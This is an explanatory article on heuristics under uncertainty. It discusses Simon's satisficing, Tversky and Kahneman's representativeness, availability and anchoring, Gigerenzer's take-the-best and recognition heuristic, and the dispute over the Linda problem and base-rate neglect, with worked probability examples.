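# Heuristics under lack of knowledge: when people use rules of thumb, when the rules fail, and how often they are used

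## What is a heuristic, and what problem does it solve?

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available or relevant information. People often lack the facts for a full calculation when they have to judge which of two cities is larger, whether a patient is in danger, or what price to accept for a house. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have argued about which rules of thumb people use in such cases, how well the rules work, and how often people use them.

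*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) gives a good example of a heuristic, a decision tree for heart attack patients from the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues. The doctor first asks whether the patient's systolic blood pressure has been below 91. If it has, the patient is at high risk and the questions stop. If not, the doctor asks about age, and anyone under 62.5 is at low risk. The doctor classifies the remaining patients by whether they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. The tree does not use how far the pressure fell, or most of the other measurements that a hospital makes on admission.

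Blood pressure, age and heartbeat are cues here. A cue is a piece of information about an option that helps predict what the person wants to know. A bias is a systematic departure of judgments from a stated standard, such as probability theory or the true value. The standard must be stated because a judgment can meet one standard and miss another.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

A roulette player knows the possible bets, the possible results and the probability of each result. Economists call this situation risk. The textbook solution is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Under uncertainty, some of the options, outcomes or probabilities are unknown.

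Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, distinguish two kinds of missing knowledge. They use "ambiguity" when a person can list everything that might happen but does not know the probabilities, and "uncertainty" when nobody can make a complete list in advance. A horse race is roughly a case of ambiguity, because the runners are known but their chances of winning are not. For uncertainty, they borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's example of planning a picnic, where things may happen that the planner never thought of.

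Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the standard source for the theory of rational choice without given probabilities. Savage proved that if a person's bets satisfy certain rules of consistency, that person acts as though assigning a probability to every possible state of affairs and maximising expected value. The theory can therefore cover a problem that comes without odds, because the person can supply them. Savage restricted the theory to what he called a small world and thought it "preposterous" to apply it elsewhere, as Binmore (2017) recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Savage's son, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), quotes two proverbs that illustrate the difference between small and large worlds: "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." In a small world, a person can consider every possible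 future in advance. As Binmore reads Savage, the person makes snap judgments about what to believe in each future, finds that some of them clash, and revises them until they are consistent; only then do the axioms apply. In a large world, there are too many possible futures to consider, and some are unknown.

Some problems cannot be solved by calculation even when nothing about them is unknown. In chess, the rules are complete and there is no chance, but there are around 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many for a person or a computer to search for the best move. Artinger and colleagues call such problems intractable and group them with uncertainty, because in both cases the best option cannot be found.

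Binmore points out that Savage's axioms require only that a person's bets be consistent with one another. A gambler who feels lucky and bets consistently at roulette on the wrong odds is therefore unbiased by the standard of the axioms, even though the odds they assume are far from the wheel's actual odds.

### Simon's alternative

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon wrote that the classical theory of rational choice requires a person to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and know either what each option will bring or how probable each result is. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing them with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power people actually have, an idea now called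 bounded rationality.

Its best-known form is satisficing. Someone selling a house sets an aspiration level, $15,000 in Simon's example, and classes each price as satisfactory or unsatisfactory rather than giving every price its own value. Simon argued that taking the first satisfactory offer is reasonable when offers arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may never have both offers to choose from. After several poor offers, the seller can lower the aspiration level. Simon also tried the idea on chess. From a middle-game position, eight moves by each player allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. In each of two positions, he cut the number to examine to fewer than 100 by looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions and giving up a move when the opponent had a good answer.

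Todd and Gigerenzer object to repairing the classical theory by counting the time and effort of thinking, so that a person searches for information until the next piece takes more effort than it is worth. They argue that to compute this stopping point, a person must already know what further search is likely to bring, which can take more knowledge and calculation than the original problem did. A house seller who satisfices needs only an aspiration level, the lowest price they will accept. But Todd and Gigerenzer concede that choosing a good aspiration level can itself take a lot of deliberation.

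Simon offered these simplifications as procedures that people often seem to use, based on what he called casual empiricism. He left open how often and in what circumstances people use them, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

### Two research traditions

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the research program known as heuristics and biases. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people assess probabilities with a small number of rules that are generally useful but sometimes "lead to severe and systematic errors". They compared this to judging distance by how sharp an object looks. The rule has some validity because distant objects do look blurrier, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that three rules, representativeness, availability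 and anchoring, work the same way. Their evidence was the errors, since a pattern of mistakes that a rule would produce is a sign that people are using it.

In the 1990s, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin started a rival programme on what they call fast-and-frugal heuristics. They write each rule as steps exact enough to program, which specify where to look for information, when to stop looking, and how to decide based on what was found. They then test how accurately the rule predicts real-world facts, such as city populations, and in what kinds of environment it does well. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that the earlier work took a word for methods that make computers smart and used it to explain why people are not smart, and that it offered one-word labels instead of worked-out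 models. They also argue that ignoring information makes predictions more accurate in some environments, so a heuristic does not always sacrifice accuracy to save effort.

Artinger and colleagues trace the disagreement to Simon. In their account, Simon studied situations where the conditions of the classical theory fail, while Tversky and Kahneman assumed that the conditions hold and attributed deviations from the theory to flaws in people's minds. Gigerenzer co-wrote this account, which is only partly fair. Tversky and Kahneman's article opens with elections, the guilt of defendants and the future value of the dollar, which are clearly large-world questions. But many of the problems they gave their subjects included the numbers needed for probability theory to give a single right answer. In one, for example, two thirds of the balls in an urn were one colour.

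The two programmes disagree about how well heuristics serve people, but both hold that people rely on them for a large part of their judgments. Critics of both programmes doubt that people rely on heuristics that much.

### One choice, three rules

A cue's validity is the share of pairs in which it points to the right option, counting only pairs where it distinguishes between the two options. If a cue is right in *R* such pairs and wrong in *W*, its validity is *R* / (*R* + *W*).

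Data on homelessness in American cities from *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) show how to calculate a cue's validity. Among four of the cities, Los Angeles has the highest rate of homelessness, followed by Chicago, New York and New Orleans. Only Los Angeles and New York have rent control, so this cue separates four of the six possible pairs. It points to the city with the higher rate in three of those four pairs but to the wrong city when New York is compared with Chicago, so its validity is .75. Across all fifty cities in the data, its validity is .90, the highest of six cues. The amount of public housing has the lowest validity of the six across the fifty cities, but among these four it points to the right city in every pair it separates. A cue's validity therefore depends on the set of objects being compared, and a small sample can rank the cues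 in the wrong order.

Suppose someone has to say which of two cities, A or B, has more inhabitants, and knows three yes-or-no facts about each. Only A has a football team in the top division, and only B has a trade-fair site and a university. Let the validities of these three cues be .9, .7 and .6, respectively.

Take-the-best checks the cues from most to least valid and uses the first one that differs between the options to decide. Here that cue is the football team, so the answer is A, without using the other two facts. Tallying weights all cues equally and counts how many favour each option. One favours A and two favour B, so the answer is B.

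Weighted adding multiplies each cue by a weight for its importance, adds the results, and chooses the option with the higher total. A natural weight is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) for a cue of validity *v*. If the cues are independent of one another given which city is larger (the naive Bayes assumption), and both cities are equally likely beforehand to be the larger one, then the odds from the separate cues multiply, so their logarithms add. The three weights are 2.20, .85 and .41. City A scores 2.20 and city B scores 1.26, so the answer is A. The football team cue alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that A is larger, and the other two cues reduce these to about 2.6 to 1, or a probability of 72 per cent.

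If the validities are .8, .75 and .7 and nothing else changes, the weights become 1.39, 1.10 and .85, and B's two cues together are worth 1.95. Weighted adding switches from A to B, which has a probability of about 64 per cent of being right. Take-the-best still gives A, and tallying still gives B.

| Rule | Validities .9, .7, .6 | Validities .8, .75, .7 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | A (football team decides) | A (football team decides) |
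| Tallying | B (2 cues against 1) | B (2 cues against 1) |
| Weighted adding | A (2.20 against 1.26) | B (1.95 against 1.39) |

Weighted adding and tallying are compensatory, which means several weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one. Take-the-best is non-compensatory, so once the football-team cue favors one option, no cue further down the list can reverse the choice.

### When choices cannot tell the rules apart

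With validities of .9, .7 and .6, someone who answers A may have stopped at the football team or weighed all three cues, and we can't tell which from the answer. This is an example of a general result.

Weighted adding and take-the-best always choose the same option if, with the weights ordered from largest to smallest, each weight is larger than the sum of all those after it, as in 1, ½, ¼, ⅛. If the first cue on which two options differ favours A, take-the-best chooses A. Weighted adding does too, because the earlier cues are level and, even if every later cue favours B, B gains less from them than A already has. But if some weight is smaller than the sum of those after it, the two rules can disagree. They do so when the options are level on all earlier cues, that cue favours A, and all the later ones favour B. This can happen with the second set of validities, where a weight of 1.39 is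 less than the sum of those after it, 1.95.

The proof depends on yes-or-no cues, because with measured quantities a large difference on a minor cue can outweigh a small difference on a major one. It also requires both rules to rank the cues in the same order.

Weights that satisfy the condition are not especially common in practice. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Özgür Şimşek fitted weighted-adding rules to 51 real data sets, from biology to sports. In the yes-or-no versions of the data, only 17 per cent of the fitted rules had such weights, averaged across the data sets. Yet the first cue that differed gave the same answer as the full weighted sum in 96 per cent of pairs in the median data set, and in 77 per cent in the worst. Şimşek ordered the cues by weight, whereas take-the-best orders them by validity. The three-cue example shows why agreement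 is so common. If it doesn't matter which city is which, two cities can differ on three yes-or-no cues in thirteen patterns. In twelve of them, take-the-best and weighted adding agree for any weights that get smaller down the list. They can disagree only on the pattern in the example, where the best cue favours one city and the other two cues favour the other city.

An experimenter who picks pairs at random will thus collect mostly choices that fit both rules, and has to look for the few pairs on which the rules predict different choices. Even those pairs may not show which rule a person used, because the person's own weights may fall off more steeply than the ones the experimenter calculated. Someone who adds up all three cues but gives the football team a weight of 4, the trade-fair site 2 and the university 1 will make the same choices as take-the-best on every pair, under either set of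 validities. Ruling this out takes evidence other than the choices, such as how long people take or which facts they look up.

### Working well, matching and being in use

Writers on heuristics often confuse three claims. The first is that a heuristic works well, meaning that someone who followed it would often be right. The second is that people's behaviour matches it. The usual measure of this is the adherence rate, the share of a person's choices that agree with the heuristic's predictions, whatever process produced them. The third is that people use the heuristic, meaning that they go through its steps and ignore the information it leaves out.

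None of the three implies another. The heart attack tree classified patients more accurately than some complicated statistical methods, but statisticians built it from data, so its accuracy is no evidence about how doctors think. Todd and Gigerenzer's group assembled share portfolios from the companies that people most often recognised, in the spirit of the recognition heuristic (of two options, bet on the one you have heard of). These portfolios matched and often beat the choices of professional stock pickers, but Todd and Gigerenzer add that this does not prove that investors choose in that way. Matching people's choices does not prove that they use a rule either, because take-the-best and weighted adding can lead to the same choice. Someone who simply remembers from an atlas that A has the larger population also matches take-the-best.

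Some economists would say that the last claim does not matter. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by the accuracy of its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions, and on that view it is enough for a rule to predict choices. Simon wanted models of the process itself, as do most psychologists. This standard applies to elaborate theories as much as to simple ones. Gigerenzer and Brighton quote the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wrote that a baseball player catching a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. They answer that there is no evidence of any such calculation, and that experiments point to a much simpler method, in which the fielder watches the ball and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. If that reasoning is sound, it also applies to take-the-best, and the rate at which people's choices match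 the rule is not enough to show that they use it.

### How wide the word is

How often people use heuristics also depends on what counts as one, and researchers have not agreed on a definition. As recently as 2024, *Simon's scissors* (Marewski, Katsikopoulos and Guercini) proposed a new one to cover all heuristics.

Suppose four people compare cities A and B, using three facts with validities of .9, .7 and .6. Anna knows only about A's football team, and says A. Ben knows all three facts but considers only the football team, and says A. Carla also knows all three, and knows that some are better guides than others, but she just counts how many favor each city, and says B. David weights the three facts, adds them up and says A.

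Simon sometimes used "satisficing" for everything that falls short of optimising. In that sense all four are using heuristics, as is nearly everyone who has made a judgment in a large world. Gigerenzer and Brighton intend a narrower meaning, since they contrast heuristics with weighing and adding all information. But they say that using less information can mean ignoring cues, weights, or the dependencies between cues. David ignored the dependencies when he treated a football team and a university as separate evidence, because cities with a team are probably more likely to have a university as well. Read literally, their definition therefore counts David's procedure as a heuristic, even though it is the procedure take-the-best is supposed to compete with.

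A stricter definition counts only people who leave out information they have. Ben and Carla meet it, Carla because she disregarded what she knew about the quality of the cues. David does not, because he used all his facts and their weights. An even stricter definition counts only people who decide on a single cue while knowing others that bear on the question, and only Ben meets that one. So the number of the four people who used a heuristic is four, two or one, depending on the definition.

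Anna is hard to classify. She decided on one cue and gave the same answer as take-the-best. If a heuristic is a rule that ignores relevant information, she used one, because the trade fair and the university were relevant, but if it has to ignore available information, she didn't, because she used everything she had. We can't tell Anna and Ben apart from this choice alone, but they might respond differently to more information. If Anna is told the other two facts, along with validities of .8, .75 and .7, she may well change her answer to B, whereas Ben will stay with A if he is really following take-the-best.

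## Do people's errors show that they used heuristics?

Researchers cannot watch the steps by which someone judges a probability, so Tversky and Kahneman inferred them from people's mistakes. They proposed that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one. When the two questions have different answers, this shortcut produces an error, and the direction of the error depends on which easier question the person answered. A researcher who suspects a particular shortcut can therefore write a problem on which it gives the wrong answer and see whether people give that answer.

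### Three heuristics, with an experiment for each

Representativeness means judging how likely something is to belong to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman had subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly picked at random from a file on 100 professionals. They told one group that the file covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other group the reverse. Both groups then judged the probability that each sketch described an engineer.

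The two groups gave nearly the same answers, although the mix should have made a large difference. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer are the odds before reading it multiplied by how many times better it fits an engineer than a lawyer. The fit is the same for both groups, so the first group's odds should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the second group's. If a sketch fits engineers three times as well as lawyers, for example, the right answers are 88 and 56 per cent. Both groups knew how to use the mix, because without a sketch they answered 70 and 30 per cent. But both said 50 per cent for "Dick", an able, well-liked married man whose sketch fits either profession equally well, as expected if they judged by resemblance alone.

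Availability means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When subjects estimated how many different committees could be formed from a group of ten people, their median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The true number is 45 in both cases, because each choice of two members leaves a group of eight. But small committees are easier to imagine, since ten people can be split into five separate pairs, while any two groups of eight must share members.

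Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, though knowing more about the topic might.

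In an article based on his 2002 Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman drew on attribute substitution, a more general account that he had developed with the psychologist Shane Frederick. On this account, someone who has to judge one attribute, such as probability, reports another that comes to mind more readily, such as similarity, often without noticing the switch. Representativeness and availability fit this description well, but anchoring fits less well because the number on the wheel is a starting point and not the answer to an easier question.

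Researchers can test whether people substitute one attribute for another by measuring the substitute separately and checking whether it predicts people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman did this in their best-known problem.

### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second answer.

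It cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Write *T* for "Linda is a bank teller" and *F* for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Bank tellers are either feminists or not, so

P(*T*) = P(*T* and *F*) + P(*T* and not *F*).

The last term is zero or more, so P(*T* and *F*) can never exceed P(*T*). This is called the conjunction rule. Suppose that 1,000 women fit the description, that 50 of them are bank tellers, and that 45 of those 50 are feminists. The probabilities are then 5 per cent for a bank teller and 4.5 per cent for a feminist bank teller. If all 50 were feminists, the two probabilities would be equal. The rule holds whatever the facts about Linda are, so researchers can check people's answers against it even when nobody knows the true probability.

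To measure resemblance, the researchers asked 88 other students to rank eight statements about Linda by how closely she resembles the typical member of the class each statement describes. Of these students, 85 per cent put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Other groups ranked the same statements by probability, and the average ranks in the two tasks correlated at .98. This is better evidence for representativeness than the error alone, because resemblance predicted the order of the whole list, including statements that could be ranked in any order without breaking a rule of probability. But the correlation is between group averages, so it does not show how any one student reached an answer.

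The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. If so, their answer broke no rule of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tested this and other explanations with several different versions of the problem.

| Version of the Linda problem | People | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
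| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each; graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

When the wording left little room for misreading, the errors became less common, but many people still made them. The low rate among the graduate students suggests that some of the errors came from not knowing the rule or not seeing that it applied.

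Doctors made the same kind of error about patients. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, for example, they ranked partial paralysis, which is rare in such cases, as less likely than partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors' rankings broke the conjunction rule. When the researchers asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that each symptom was the patient's only one, 60 said they had not.

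### The disease test

One person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease?

Take 1,000 people. One has the disease and tests positive. Of the 999 who are healthy, 5 per cent, or about 50, also test positive. So about 51 people test positive and one of them is ill, which makes the chance about 2 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

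(0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 ÷ 0.05095 ≈ 0.0196.

A positive result is 20 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one, so it raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 20:999. The result is strong evidence of disease, but the disease is so rare that a person who tests positive is still probably healthy.

The physician Ward Casscells and two colleagues put a version of this problem to 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School in 1978. Only 18 per cent gave the answer of 2 per cent, and nearly half said 95 per cent. Those who said 95 per cent seem to have ignored how common the disease is (its base rate), just as the subjects in the earlier experiment ignored the mix of engineers and lawyers. This mistake is usually called base-rate neglect.

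### Are the labels too vague?

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, complains that heuristics such as representativeness explain "too little and too much". They explain too little because nobody has specified when people use each one or what steps it involves. They explain too much because one of them will fit almost any error once the results are known. If people give the base rate too little weight, a researcher can attribute this to representativeness, and if they give it too much, the researcher can say they anchored on the base rate and adjusted too little.

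Kahneman and Tversky replied that they did not need to define representativeness in advance, because an experimenter can measure it by asking people. That is a good answer for the Linda problem, because they did ask people, and the rankings could have come out differently. It is a weaker answer for the disease test, where it is unclear what is supposed to resemble what. Measuring representativeness also doesn't let a researcher predict whether people will use resemblance or an anchor in a new problem.

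Gigerenzer also doubts that the conjunction rule is the right standard for the Linda problem. "Probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and "and" does not always join two conditions that must both hold. He cites studies in which 10 to 20 per cent of people seemed to read the longer statement as "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is a feminist", and 20 to 50 per cent took the shorter one to imply that she is not a feminist. Someone who reads the question either way can prefer the longer statement without breaking any rule. These readings are common enough to explain a good part of the 85 per cent, though probably not the errors of people who rated bets or symptoms.

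### Asking for frequencies

Gigerenzer's best-known evidence is that many of the errors go away when the question asks for a number of people instead of a probability. In the frequency version of the Linda problem, the experimenter says that 100 people fit the description and asks how many of them are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer 1991) reports that this version reduced errors from 91 to 22 per cent in a 1988 study by the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, and lists 44 people for each version. In a second experiment with 23 people, errors fell from 83 to 17 per cent. Fiedler's subjects ranked several statements in the probability version and gave numbers in the frequency version, so the two versions differed in the type of answer as well as the wording.

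Gigerenzer reports that correct answers to the disease-test problem rose from 12 per cent with the original wording to 76 per cent with a frequency version. The figures come from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who gave the original to 25 Stanford students and the frequency version to 50. The frequency version describes 1,000 Americans chosen by lottery and asks how many of those who test positive will have the disease. It also states that the test detects every case and that the people are a random sample, which the original does not. Cosmides and Tooby tried other versions to separate the effects of these changes, and found that most of the improvement came from the frequencies. When another 25 students also marked the sick and the positive cases on a grid of 100 squares, 23 got the right answer.

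Gigerenzer explains errors on the disease test without heuristics. With counts, a person only has to compare the one true positive with all 51 positives. With percentages, they must first multiply each rate by the share of people it applies to. On this view, people fail the original problem because its format makes the calculation longer. The Linda problem involves no such calculation, so it needs a different explanation. One possibility is that "how many" has a clearer meaning than "how probable".

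### What the change of wording does

Tversky and Kahneman had already found the effect of frequencies in 1983, but explained it differently. They asked students what percentage of men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65 per cent of the students made it higher. When they asked instead how many of 100 surveyed men were in each group, only 25 per cent made this error. In their view, thinking about individual men lets people see that the second group is part of the first.

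Two details of this experiment support them. Most students made the error when asked for percentages, and a percentage of men in a survey is already a frequency, so asking about frequencies is not enough to prevent the error. And the error rate fell to 31 per cent when the question still used percentages but first asked what share of the men were over 55. The extra question draws attention to the group of older men and so to the overlap. It does not shorten a calculation or clarify the word "probable", which does not appear. With both changes together, the error rate was 11 per cent.

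Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, argue that judgments of frequency can also be badly biased. In an example from their earlier work, subjects estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing" and, in a separate question, how many have "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Gigerenzer answers that published accounts of the study conflict on whether the same people gave both estimates. Even if they did, he argues, other tasks came between the two questions, so the estimates do not show that anyone was inconsistent. He adds that he never claimed that frequencies always help, and that researchers should explain when they do.

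If his answer is right, the subjects were not being illogical, but the result is still evidence about how they made their estimates. When students had a minute to list words of one kind or the other, they produced an average of 6.4 ending in "ing" and 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter. People thus gave higher estimates for the words that were easier to recall, as the availability heuristic predicts.

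Ralph Hertwig, who had worked on the Linda problem with Gigerenzer, suspected that some people misread "and" in the frequency version too. Asked how many women are "feminists and bank tellers", they might count the feminists and the bank tellers together, as in "the room was full of doctors and lawyers". In 2001, Hertwig and Kahneman tested this in an adversarial collaboration, designing three experiments with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The experiments did not settle the dispute, but each side moved closer to the other. In 2004, Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson checked directly how people understood "and". Most took it to mean that both conditions must hold, and people who understood it this way still made the error. Frequency wording reduced their errors only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Misreading "and" therefore cannot be the whole explanation,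 and the large drop that Fiedler found does not occur with every frequency wording.

This account of the two later studies comes from a comment under *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The essay had argued from Gigerenzer's figures that people do not generally use representativeness. It reasoned that Linda's description is the same in both versions, so she resembles a feminist bank teller just as much, yet most of the errors disappear in the frequency version. The essay's author withdrew this view after reading the later studies. The argument fails because people can use different methods for different questions. A student may go by resemblance when asked what is probable and count cases when asked how many. The 22 per cent error rate in the frequency version is therefore little evidence of how the 91 per cent reached their answer in the probability version.

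### The "bias bias"

Gigerenzer (2018) argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* that researchers have a bias toward seeing systematic errors where there are only random errors or none at all. Two of his examples concern patterns that researchers had explained by the representativeness and availability heuristics.

Most people think that a fair coin is more likely to produce heads, heads, tails (HHT) than three heads in a row (HHH). Tversky and Kahneman explained this by representativeness, since HHT looks more typical of a fair coin. If someone tosses a coin exactly three times, the intuition is wrong, because each string has a probability of one in eight. But the intuition is right if the person tosses the coin four times and looks for the string anywhere in the run. HHT appears in four of the 16 possible runs and HHH in only three. Each string occurs four times across the 16 runs,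 but two of the occurrences of HHH are in the same run, HHHH. The gap widens with longer strings and longer runs. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75 per cent, against about 50 per cent for HHHH.

People usually see more tosses than the few they are asked about, so the intuition matches their experience. This is a good defence of the intuition's accuracy but weaker evidence of how people reach it, because someone who prefers HHT only because it looks more random would also be right about the four tosses.

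The second example casts more doubt on inferring heuristics from errors. In a 1978 study, 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. On average they overestimated rare causes, such as botulism, and underestimated common ones, such as heart disease. Researchers concluded that rare but much-discussed dangers come to mind too easily. But whenever two sets of numbers have a similar spread and an imperfect correlation, extreme values in one tend to go with less extreme values in the other. This is regression toward the mean, and it is why very tall fathers have sons who are, on average, shorter than them. Regression works in both directions, so starting from the estimates instead of the actual deaths should reverse the pattern. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study in 2005 and found the same pattern as before, but it did reverse when they started from the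 estimates. Causes that people thought killed between 10 and 100 Americans a year actually killed about 50 to 500, so people now seemed to underestimate rare causes. Vivid stories may still inflate the estimates for some causes of death, but the overall pattern is not evidence that they do.

The result of the engineers and lawyers experiment has also proved less reliable than it first seemed. Gigerenzer and two colleagues had subjects draw the sketches blindly from an urn, so that they could see that the choice was random. The subjects' answers were closer to Bayes' rule than to what they would have been if subjects had ignored the mix of engineers and lawyers. Gigerenzer also compared all the studies he knew of that used the uninformative sketch of Dick in the original way. The two groups' answers should be the same if people ignore the mix, and 40 percentage points apart if they rely on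 it entirely. The studies found differences from zero to 37 points. So whether people neglect base rates depends heavily on details of the experiment, some of which nobody has identified.

Gigerenzer also objects to comparing these errors with optical illusions, which persist even when people know about them. In one study, 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could use percentages to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. After they learned to turn the percentages into counts of patients, 87 per cent could work it out. Students who took a two-hour course in the method went from 10 to 90 per cent correct on similar problems and did as well three months later.

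### How much the two camps disagree

Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that most of the dispute about human rationality is rhetoric. Kahneman and Tversky's side holds that people often break the rules of probability, and that heuristics explain many of these errors. Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby hold that people often follow the rules, especially when they reason about frequencies. Both claims can be true, and neither side really denies the other's. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that using heuristics "does not preclude the use of other procedures", and Gigerenzer teaches doctors to reason better, which assumes that they make mistakes.

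Samuels and colleagues use the same point against one of Gigerenzer's bolder arguments. Many statisticians, known as frequentists, hold that only repeated events have probabilities. They consider "the probability that Linda is a bank teller" meaningless, so no answer to the question can break the laws of probability. Samuels and colleagues reply that the right response to a meaningless question would be to express confusion, not to give a number. Also, if people found the question meaningless and answered only because they had to, their answers should be scattered at random, but they are not.

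They propose a way to end the dispute over how well people reason, but they say there is still disagreement about how people reason, including whether explanations such as representativeness are adequate.

### From an error to a process

An error can show that someone did not use a particular rule, but it does not show what they did instead. If someone understands the Linda question as intended and picks the feminist bank teller, they did not apply the conjunction rule. People can also reach the same answer in different ways, only some of which involve a heuristic. On the disease test, one person may answer 95 per cent by subtracting the 5 per cent of false positives from 100, having confused the share of healthy people who test positive with the share of positives who are healthy. Another may assume that a patient who gets tested is as likely to be ill as not, perhaps because patients usually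 have symptoms. Bayes' rule then gives 1 ÷ 1.05, or 95 per cent. A third may never have learned how to combine the numbers and may pick one that looks right.

A theory of how people reach their answers gains more support when it predicts how those answers will change. Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups to rate the probability of one statement about Linda on a nine-point scale. The average was 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 4.5 for the feminist bank teller. The first two statements are logically equivalent, so they must be equally probable. The people who rated "bank teller" did not see the other two statements, so they had no particular reason to read it as "bank teller but not a feminist". Resemblance predicts the order of the ratings, because each statement adds a little more of the feminism that fits Linda's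 description. This order is stronger evidence for representativeness than the finding that 85 per cent of people judged "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller".

Correct answers are just as hard to interpret. If a file contains 70 engineers and 30 lawyers and a sketch sounds like an engineer, a person who goes by resemblance and a person who applies Bayes' rule will both say "engineer". The share of people who make an error can therefore be higher or lower than the share who used a heuristic. These experiments also don't show how common the errors are in daily life. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had constructed their problems to produce conjunction errors, and that the results were not an unbiased estimate of how often people make them.

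## When does a rule of thumb do better or worse than a fuller calculation?

Researchers can measure a rule's accuracy by programming it, running it on thousands of questions with known answers, and comparing its score with that of a statistical method that uses all the information. Simple rules have scored higher in some of these comparisons and lower in others.

### How knowing less can raise a score

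The recognition heuristic applies when someone has heard of only one of two options. They infer that this option scores higher and ignore anything else they know about it. This is sensible for city populations because newspapers mention large cities more often, so people are more likely to have heard of them. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, show that someone who follows the rule can get more answers right than a person who has heard of more cities, which they call a less-is-more effect.

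In one example, three sisters in Paris take a test on the 100 largest German cities. For each question, they choose which of two randomly drawn cities has more people. The youngest sister has heard of none of the cities, the middle sister has heard of 50, and the eldest has heard of all 100.

Two numbers measure how accurate the sisters are when they are not guessing. The recognition validity, α, is the share of pairs with exactly one recognised city in which that city is the larger one. The knowledge validity, β, is the share of right answers when a sister recognises both cities and has to rely on other facts. In the example, α is .8 and β is .6. A sister who recognises neither city guesses and is right half the time.

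Suppose there are *N* cities and a sister recognises *n* of them. She recognises exactly one city in *n*(*N* − *n*) pairs, neither in (*N* − *n*)(*N* − *n* − 1)/2 pairs, and both in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Dividing each number by the total number of pairs, *N*(*N* − 1)/2, and multiplying by the chance of a right answer gives her expected score:

*f*(*n*) = 2 (*n*/*N*) ((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)) α + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) ((*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)) ½ + (*n*/*N*) ((*n* − 1)/(*N* − 1)) β

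With 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs. The middle sister recognises only one of the two cities in 2,500 pairs, neither in 1,225 and both in 1,225. She can expect 2,000 right answers from recognition, 612.5 from guessing and 735 from her other knowledge, or 67.6 per cent in total. The eldest sister can expect 60 per cent and the youngest 50 per cent. Someone who recognised 60 cities would get the best score, 68.1 per cent.

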